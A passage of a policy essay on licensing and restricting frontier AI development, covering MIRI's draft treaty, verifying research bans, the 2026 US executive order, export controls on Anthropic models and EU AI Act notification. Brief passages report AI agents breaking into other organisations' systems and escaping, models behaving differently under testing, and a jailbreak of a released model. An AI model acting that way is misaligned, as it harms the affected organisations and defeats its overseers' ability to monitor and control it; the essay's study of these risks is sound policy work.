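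Even on Gundlach's figure, a fixed threshold loses its meaning within about five years. Whether dangerous models could be trained on very small clusters is much less certain. Sixteen leading chips can finish a 10^22 run in about a week, but for such a run to match the ability of a 10^26 run would take about two years of progress at MIRI's rate, eight at a rate of 3 and nearly 20 at Gundlach's.

### MIRI's draft treaty

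The most detailed proposal for restricting research is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). Earlier drafts, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relied on limiting computation. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because the computation AI requires falls every year and progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, which they equate to two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that a different approach to AI might need very little computation.

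The proposed limits on training are far stricter than any current law. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips, and on ways to spread a training run across many sites, which would help a developer avoid inspection. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general ability. An international technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. Governments would have to stop prohibited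 work and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

The technical body could redraw these boundaries as the field changed. In an emergency, its director could add a method to the list at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed over whether a new method was dangerous, the method would become legal again when the 30 days ended.

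The treaty exists in more than one version. A broader version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction. In Article VIII of that version, the restricted category includes all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement in the efficiency of building or using AI. This is easier to apply than the narrower version, under which officials must judge whether a result advances "toward" superintelligence, but it would cover a great deal of ordinary computer science.

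### Classifying methods instead

Classification would control who learns about a discovery. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, the American law on nuclear secrets. Under this scheme, government agencies could classify certain AI methods, and researchers could publish them only after they were declassified. Anyone who published earlier would face the same penalties as someone who leaked other classified information.

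This scheme is aimed at criminals and foreign rivals. It would do little about the dangers MIRI fears most, because a company could keep using a classified method to build stronger models. Mark and Scher expect the scheme to make the United States more competitive, whereas the treaty proposal accepts that the United States would lose its lead.

Mark and Scher cite a case in which secrecy may have mattered. In 1940 physicists withheld a report that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. Secrecy succeeded there partly because of a German mistake, and the basic physics of the bomb was already public. (An American court would also presume a classification scheme unconstitutional, since it restrains speech before publication.)

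### Whether anyone could check

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, and research can use very little of it. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, said in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that verifying its research ban was a weak point.

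Scher (2026) returned to the problem in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper catalogues 28 verification methods. Some are decades old in other fields, while others need years of engineering. Scher ranks them by informal judgement, without testing any of them against people trying to hide research.

Limiting the computation used for experiments would be the most direct check, but many experiments need very little. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) without monitoring, so about half of the methods could have been developed on unmonitored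 equipment. A lower limit would cover more of them, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Larger clusters still matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that most spending on research computation goes to things other than final training runs. Limits on chips would slow research, but nobody has publicly established by how much.

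#### Watching people

The other scarce input is expertise. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top conferences at about 70,000. A government could follow the careers of a group that size. If several leading researchers left public jobs at once, other countries would have reason to ask where they had gone. Job records would not reveal a newcomer, or an expert whose government had given them a false post.

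Inspectors could check those records by interviewing former frontier researchers about their work since the ban, perhaps with an official from each researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. This would mainly take inspectors' time, but a well-prepared liar could deceive them. Scher also suggests polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, so a result could at most justify further questions.

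Whistleblowers could reveal the existence of a secret project that no sensor would detect, and Scher rates whistleblowing among the best methods. It is also cheap by the standards of arms control. The American securities regulator offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty adds asylum for informants and their families. But a small team that believes in its work might never produce a whistleblower.

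Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and communications. This would work better on known suspects than unknown ones, because AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme. Undercover officers could pose as recruits or chip customers, but they would miss groups that deal only with people they already trust. Public warnings from national leaders would cost almost nothing and might discourage some projects, but they would not reveal hidden ones.

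A search could find notes, code and records of experiments. The draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher's later paper suggests an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent. This arrangement would remove that veto.

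#### Inside declared laboratories

Organisations with the skills to do banned research would have to declare themselves and accept closer checks. Scher also wants them to teach their staff the rules. This training would not reveal anything by itself, but it would make whistleblowing easier.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of code and documents | New training methods in company files | Reliable reviewing software, and proof that every file goes through it | Files kept elsewhere, or written to fool the software |
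| Resident auditors | Unexplained projects and meetings | Full-time inspectors in each firm | Work done off the premises |
| Monitored devices and secure offices | Banned work on company equipment | Severe loss of privacy | Work on private devices elsewhere |
| Registration of research plans | Accidental breaches | Delay, less if software does the screening | Unregistered work and unforeseen results |
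| Review before publication | Banned results in papers | Delay, and less open sharing of code | Results that nobody submits |
| Signed statements from several employees | Little directly, but liars risk punishment | Very low | Determined violators |
| Records on request | Mismatches between notes, code and computer use | Lower than for auditors | Anything left out of the records |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in ability | Access to models and skilled testers | Secret models, or models that behave differently in tests |
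| Checks on chip design software and factories | Banned improvements in chips | Co-operation from a few suppliers | Research on algorithms |

#### Watching the chips

Inspectors could also examine the code for every training run on a large, monitored cluster. This would reveal a banned method even if somebody had invented it in secret, and Scher considers it especially valuable because it stops a small hidden project from using the world's biggest clusters. Companies would have to let inspectors review their most valuable code, and inspectors would still miss any run on a secret cluster.

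Software could try to recognise banned experiments from a cluster's power and memory use. It might be able to tell training a model from running one, but it probably couldn't tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one. Inspectors could also review training data, but first someone would have to define which improvements in data are prohibited and find a reliable way to prove which data a developer had used.

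None of these methods would reliably find a few capable people with a small hidden cluster. Scher relies more on deterrence. He guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut the worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion from Ho's rate, the computation needed would take more than 20 years to fall tenfold. Progress might slow less than that, since a well-funded state could be doing the remaining research.

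### Objections to a ban on research

Dangerous and harmless research overlap. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation, which an official could reasonably have classed as a specific application. Scher accepts that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. War on the Rocks describes the same problem with equipment, since one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. The treaty would let officials correct the boundaries later, but by then people would already have read any research published in the meantime.

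The overlap is especially awkward for safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A similar method invented today could fall under the treaty's restriction on better training methods.

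The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could still study existing models and carry out small training runs. A project to detect deception in an existing model would probably be legal, while a new method for training a more obedient one might not be. Its drafters would consider lifting the ban after safety researchers had built up years of success, but critics can ask how researchers would do that without more capable models to work on. One reply is that researchers have not solved easier problems in the models they already have, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards. The objection is stronger if the failures that matter most appear only in more capable systems.

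Ideas also spread through conversation. Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and an engineer could explain one to a friend over dinner. The reply is that a ban doesn't need to stop every conversation, because most researchers want legal, paid work and investors avoid illegal projects. Someone who heard a promising idea would also still need the computing power to try it at scale. This is a fair answer for ordinary researchers, but a government with its own hidden data centre could pay them and supply the chips.

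The privacy objection is harder to answer. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let officials monitor the "whereabouts" of people who once worked on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. The version by Scher and colleagues drops the word "whereabouts" but keeps the monitoring of employment. Scher himself warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He suggests automated checks that alert a human only when they find a likely violation.

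Scher and colleagues also argue that the present course is worse for liberty, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is likely and that somebody could control it. It also doesn't address how to protect researchers whose own government misuses the monitoring.

### When AI systems do the research

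Most of these checks assume that research needs human experts, which is becoming less true as developers give more of their research and engineering to AI systems. Until AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project needs both chips and skilled people, who may talk. Once they can, it may need only chips. Tracking careers, interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers would not work on copies of an AI researcher.

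Inspectors would then have to watch what existing models were doing, which raises fewer objections than monitoring people. Software could scan users' requests and the models' answers for banned research, as companies already scan for other prohibited uses. But users could disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that inspectors would need to cover almost every cluster. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models. Somebody would then have to show that an approved model could not do AI research, and no current test can put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

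Scher also proposes preventing such models from being built or spreading. One possible rule would limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. Companies could guard the weights of models that already have the skill, although Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Neither measure would recover weights already published.

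These developments challenge the reasoning behind the draft treaty, which concentrates on training and leaves the use of existing models fairly free. That approach was based on a judgment in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The treaty proposal acknowledges that governments would have to control the use of models too once one could substantially automate AI research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from the major developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

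Some people argue for a shorter ban because AI systems could do the safety research quickly during a pause. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. An early system might be too weak to solve the safety problem, and a stronger one might be dangerous before anyone had solved it.

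## The case against requiring permission

Many people who oppose licensing agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts that the public has good reason for concern but disagrees with the remedy. He thinks the phrase "regulate AI" conflates two tasks. One is policing how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, which governments already do. The other is holding back the development of more capable models, which he thinks no single country can do.

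### Rules that only the law-abiding obey

The simplest objection to licensing is that anyone who means harm can ignore the requirement and train a model anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make this objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay written when GPT-4 was state of the art. The government then has to find the violators, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor note that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. That is about 1.7 times a year, close to Gundlach's low estimate for language models, and at that pace a tenfold fall takes a little over four years. They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most.

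Some supporters would accept that tradeoff. MIRI's treaty is openly meant to gain time, and a few years could help a lot if developers used them to secure their model weights and researchers to study safety.

The objection also assumes that the danger comes from people who would break the law, but the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would presumably have applied for any licence the law required. Criminals also depend on law-abiding suppliers to sell or rent them chips. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether a government could find a run that somebody was trying to hide.

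Guha and colleagues make a broader complaint about what they call regulatory mismatch, where a rule controls one thing but the harm comes from another. Their example is biological weapons. In an MIT exercise that was widely reported in 2023, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four possible pandemic viruses and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. Making a virus also requires a laboratory and raw materials, and they suggest that controlling those could work better than licensing language models.

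That evidence is three years old, and the argument applies less well to hacking than to biology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by April 2026. In hacking, the model itself supplies the dangerous skill, so a rule about models targets the source of the danger.

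In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that attackers already exploit insecure code and unpatched systems without advanced AI, so the answer is to fix those systems rather than require approval for models. The two remedies can work together, though, because engineers need time to repair thousands of flaws and a delay before release would give them that time.

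### Whether a licence protects large firms

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023. Microsoft published a plan the same year for licensing large models and the data centres that host them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such lobbying as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They expect licensed firms to gain political influence too, because those firms could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't know what the latest models can do.

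Other industries give this theory some support. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will license health-care jobs. Another study found that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. But studies of previously unregulated health professions found that licensing improved the quality of care, so licensing can protect both the public and incumbents.

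The AI companies' behaviour in 2026 fits the theory less easily. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called in June for compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI is motivated by both real concern and self-interest, because a compulsory review would favour rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

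OpenAI was less keen on government oversight when it applied to its own product. When the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners that officials had approved, OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Phone calls from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, helped stop even a purely voluntary review in May, according to Görgen (2026) in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. If licensing simply benefited the big AI companies, more of them would probably support it.

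Critics rarely say how much a newcomer would have to pay for a licence. Guha and colleagues mention a median of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, but that figure includes research and development, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a licence. An application costs roughly the same whatever the size of the training run, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller one. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 0.25 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion run and 9 per cent to the cost of a $56 million run.

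A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $56 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 10^15 operations a second per chip, because it needs about 28 million chip-hours. A threshold at that level exempts nearly every small firm, but it still covers a start-up with enough money to challenge OpenAI, which is the newcomer whose absence would most harm competition.

Lawmakers could require licences only from large companies. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed something like this in 2023, with licences only for platforms above a certain number of users and level of sales. Guha and colleagues reply that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. Exempting small companies protects competition, but it may miss the next company to build something dangerous.

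### The White House considers the drug model

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which alarmed some federal officials. A few weeks later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, though people dispute whether that comparison suits a technology with so many uses. Tom's Hardware reports that one early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory.

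Objections followed at once. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, said that American laboratories were not the real problem. He predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and said the country should therefore strengthen its defences. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, said publicly that the administration did not pick winners and losers. By 21 May, when Trump was due to sign the order, it was voluntary and a clause ruled out a licence. Its main request was for 90 days' access to the most capable models before launch.

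Opponents objected even to a voluntary review. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks each spoke to the president in the hours before the ceremony, and he cancelled it while some of the invited executives were already flying in. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that Sacks feared a voluntary review would become a licence in practice.

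Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The largest change shortened the period of access from 90 days to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

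Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order counts them from the release to trusted partners, which may happen before the public release. The framework does not require a developer to describe a training run in advance, wait for an answer or act on the results, and a developer that stays out faces no penalty. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

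The episode is good evidence of the political force of the argument about China, but it doesn't show that approval would have slowed American developers, because none of them ever had to apply. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, and add that giving officials a role in choosing trusted partners lets the government favour some companies. But they think people who fear government meddling were wrong to cheer the postponement, because without a settled process officials would still seek access to models, privately and on terms that changed from case to case.

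### Political power over developers

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed a licence requirement on one company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and its account, published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, gives much better support to Mills's report of the requirement. Anthropic needed the department's permission before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited export laws, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

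Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday and was unavailable by Friday.

A jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, apparently prompted the controls. Gold reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that other public models had similar weaknesses, and that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Section 3(c) of the order did not prevent this, because it limits only Section 3 and does not affect export law.

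Critics already had a reason to distrust official motives. Earlier in the year, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology. The two sides had disagreed about Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, mainly over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance of Americans, as Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with Persuasion.

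Castro argues that this dispute would have been very different if the government could also have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. A company that expects to need a permit has good reason to avoid quarrels with the people who issue it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a similar danger in the June order. He told The Register, a technology news site, that the administration could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with it.

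Neither Bloomberg nor CNN reported any evidence that the June letter was retaliation, and a security flaw is a plausible reason for it. But the letter shows that an official can shut down a leading product without giving a public explanation.

Supporters of licensing can argue from the same events that a statute would restrain officials, since Lutnick needed no AI licensing law to act as he did. A statute could require officials to give written reasons, meet deadlines and defend a refusal in court. The senators' 2026 draft would have done some of this. Courts do have some power here. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports briefly that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive against Anthropic. ControlAI's commission, which would limit either party's majority, would be another check.

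These are real safeguards, but a new licence would add to the export powers unless Congress narrowed those too. Officials could also block a training run with less public attention than a release, because no customer would notice the loss of a model that had never been trained. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to recall, so its disappearance was news within hours.

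### What delay costs

Developers release new models every few months, and regulators seldom work that fast. Castro notes that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Guha and colleagues report that the median drug review time fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers found that some of the time saved may come from accepting weaker evidence. An AI regulator under pressure to keep up could also accept weaker evidence to save time.

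The government may also have too few examiners. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, has enough staff to handle a 90-day queue. They cite an observer who counted six model releases in three months. The centre reportedly carried out 40 evaluations before the order, though Görgen describes a struggle in which intelligence agencies were taking over some of that work.

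The moral version of the argument is that people lose benefits while they wait. Koonin points out that most countries could live without nuclear weapons, but restraint in AI means giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. He doubts that any government could maintain that restraint for long, because doctors, farmers and patients would press for an end to it.

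The size of the loss depends on what the delay holds up. Suppose that AI will lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year, and that a 90-day review pushes every one of them back by 90 days. The delay then costs about 25,000 lives. Suppose also that the review makes a disaster that would kill 10 million people less likely. It saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than

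25,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0025

or a quarter of a percentage point. (The numbers are invented.) Opponents can dispute the benefit, which is zero if officials cannot tell a dangerous project from a safe one. Supporters can dispute the cost. A scientist can go on using last year's model while officials examine the next one, and most new treatments must go through long clinical trials whatever happens to the model.

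The cost of waiting for permission also depends on when the review happens. A company that left 100,000 rented chips idle while it waited would lose about $3.5 million a day, even at $1.44 per chip per hour, the lowest price Narayanan and Kapoor quote for an older chip. But it could apply months earlier, while it was still building the data centre. If the review is of a finished model, the company can use the chips to train the next one in the meantime.

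The only recent American example was fairly short, with Anthropic's two models under export controls for 18 days. That was a check on finished products, and it involved a cabinet secretary personally and a company worth more than $900 billion. A small developer in an ordinary queue might wait much longer.

Some precautions cause little delay. The Institute for Law & AI argues in an essay that governments should first adopt the many policies that improve safety without slowing innovation much. Its approach, "radical optionality", aims to keep democratic governments able to make good decisions later. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a review might speed up the use of AI, because large companies may hesitate to install a model whose risks nobody has checked.

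### Open-weight models and university research

Licensing could also reduce the number of people who can examine AI. According to Guha and colleagues, much of what outsiders know about large models comes from open models and independent research. If registration or licensing burdened those researchers, the government would lose some of the information it wanted. Guha and colleagues also expect openness to help people find and fix security flaws in AI, as it has in ordinary software.

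Narayanan and Kapoor worry about everyone relying on a few licensed models. One security flaw could then expose thousands of products. If most employers screened applicants with the same model, a person rejected by one employer might be rejected by all of them. A handful of companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss, and could shift their users' opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that universities, charities and many companies build and test advanced models.

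The usual answer is that a high threshold leaves such groups alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is a useful test of it. Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, took 384 Nvidia A100 chips about 60 days, at a cost they put below $1 million. At the chip's top speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, the run comes to at most

384 × 5.2 million seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

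That is less than a fifteenth of the lowest compute threshold in any of the bills before Congress, so none of them would have covered it on that basis. The stricter proposals would have. MIRI's treaty would require inspectors to approve a run of that size. ControlAI would not require a training licence, but it would require a licence for the site, because the cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^17 operations a second, just over ControlAI's limit for a data centre. Many universities could have a cluster that large.

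A threshold also doesn't help a researcher who wants to download a large model that someone else trained. The developer might need a licence, and its conditions could rule out publishing the weights. ControlAI, for instance, would ask every applicant for a way to shut the model down, which a developer cannot provide once other people have copied the weights.

Supporters of licensing see this as a strength. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in June because it ran the model itself, whereas a mistaken decision to publish would be permanent. Which view is stronger depends on the model. For one like Falcon, outside study has clear benefits and the danger is small. The case for openness is weaker for a model that can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, because criminals might be the first to study it.

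### Rivals abroad

Koonin doubts that other countries would hold back with the United States. In his reading of history, governments keep agreements that cost them little and abandon the ones that hurt. He cites climate treaties, whose results have fallen far short of their promises. AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger. Democracies would mostly comply in public view, while closed states could do as they liked, and a treaty could end up restraining the wrong side. (He thinks inspectors would have far less to look for than they do with nuclear weapons.)

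His second point is that AI companies could escape regulation more easily than banks can. Bank regulators have power because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its models. Moving is easier for a small developer than for a large one. A company that depends on a hundred thousand chips and the power to run them cannot move quickly, and under Belfield's plan a country without an approved system of regulation could not import the chips.

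The advantage a country would lose by requiring a licence depends on how far behind its rivals are. Koonin and Castro both assert that rivals will carry on developing AI, but neither measures the gap. Sacks's six-month forecast covered only hacking skills. The Decoder describes Chinese open models as slightly behind and far cheaper.

A short lead can survive short reviews if the developer can keep working during them. A developer that is six months ahead and waits one month for approval of each model falls back by only one month in total if it prepares the next model while officials study the last. If each project has to wait for the one before, the developer loses a month every time and its lead is gone after six models. Requiring approval before training makes this second outcome more likely, because the wait comes at the start of the work.

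A licence might also protect America's lead. If a rival state stole a model, as Smith fears, it would catch up at once. A licence that required strong security would slow American companies somewhat but keep rivals from catching up through theft.

Controls can also hurt allies more than rivals. One complaint, in a comment accompanying Schneider's podcast during the June restrictions, was that Canadians had lost access to the American models while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China.

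Koonin notes that his Hoover colleague, the historian Niall Ferguson, disagrees and considers the race dangerous enough to justify a rapid move towards AI arms control between the United States and China. Koonin would seek agreement only on narrow dangers, such as AI designed to make biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Domestically, he would replace approval with access to information. Companies would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and a government body could read them in confidence. The body could also require a company to reduce a risk before it became a public crisis. This power resembles a licence condition, but the company could begin its work without asking permission.

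## The case for declaration without permission

Koonin would let officials read a company's records of past work. A duty of declaration goes further by requiring the company to tell the government about a large project in advance, though the government cannot block the project.

The argument for requiring declaration but not permission is that governments still know too little to judge AI research projects well. Guha and colleagues, who are wary of licensing, want lawmakers to begin with rules that help the government learn about emerging risks, such as requirements to report harmful incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of regulation for now.

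### What a declaration buys

Suppose the firm with the 10^27 FLOP run files a notice a month before training starts. The run takes about 116 days, so officials have nearly five months before the model is complete. They can use that time to find testers, ask how the firm will protect the weights, or warn banks and power companies that a better hacking tool may be coming.

Officials can also check the notice against other records. If the firm declares 100,000 chips and its supplier's accounts show 200,000, they can ask about the difference. A false notice is also fairly easy to prosecute, since the state needs only the filing and the computer logs, and doesn't have to convince a court that the firm's model was dangerous.

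A firm that only has to declare its plans loses almost no time, because it can keep working while officials read the notice. But if the notice describes an alarming plan, officials can only ask questions, and the firm can start training while it drafts the answers. The notice is also limited to what the firm knows, and before training the firm can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

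### Europe's duty to notify

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act is the main law of this kind now in force. It gives a firm two weeks to declare a model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks can start on the day the firm learns that it will cross the threshold, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a firm should work out whether it will.

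Before starting its main training run, a firm should estimate how much computation the model will take in total. An annex describes two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the firm has to notify the Commission, so notice can be due before training begins. If the estimate is below that threshold, the firm has to keep track of the computation it has used and expects to use for as long as the model exists. The Commission treats any later training by the same firm as part of the same model, so a model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold a year after its launch.

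The notice can be very short. It should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the firm reached it. The guidelines do not require a safety plan or a description of the firm's security at this stage.

A firm that wants to avoid the "systemic risk" label has to disclose more than one that accepts it. It should give the Commission test scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training methods. The firm cannot argue that its safeguards make the model acceptable, because the label depends on what the model can do. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

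The Act does not explicitly require notice before the run. If our firm finished its estimate the day before training and took the full two weeks to notify, its cluster would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations by the time the notice arrived, eleven times the threshold. The firm would have trouble defending that delay, since the Act also requires notice "without delay" and a firm that books its chips months ahead should know much sooner that it will cross the threshold. Still, the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind firms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

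A larger gap is that the duty applies only to firms that place a model on the European market. Secret in-house models may therefore fall outside it, though they are among those that supporters of early notice most want to know about.

If a firm fails to notify, the Commission can apply the label anyway and fine the firm. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. New York's fine for failing to file would reach only $116,000 over our firm's whole run.

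### What Europe has enforced

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office can also test a model before release and restrict access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Most developers would lose a lot if they were shut out of Europe, so they have reason to take the Commission's questions seriously. But these powers do not let the Commission forbid training.

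The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The state can punish firms for incorrect or misleading answers, which is the penalty for lying that supporters want. But neither set reportedly dealt with late or missing notices under Article 52, so there is no public test yet of what happens to a firm that stays silent about a run.

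On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the escapes of their AI agents, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies do report incidents but that Brussels still lacks an overall view. Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

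Her last point is a problem for any system that relies on companies' own reports. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Planned computation is easier to declare, because a firm has to budget for it.

The Commission can also learn of a model in other ways. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel through which companies that build on another company's model can report its developer. The law also lets a scientific panel of 60 independent experts alert the Commission to a model that may deserve the label. Most of these people would notice a model only once it was in use, though an employee who knew of a planned training run could report it earlier.

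### The American reporting duty

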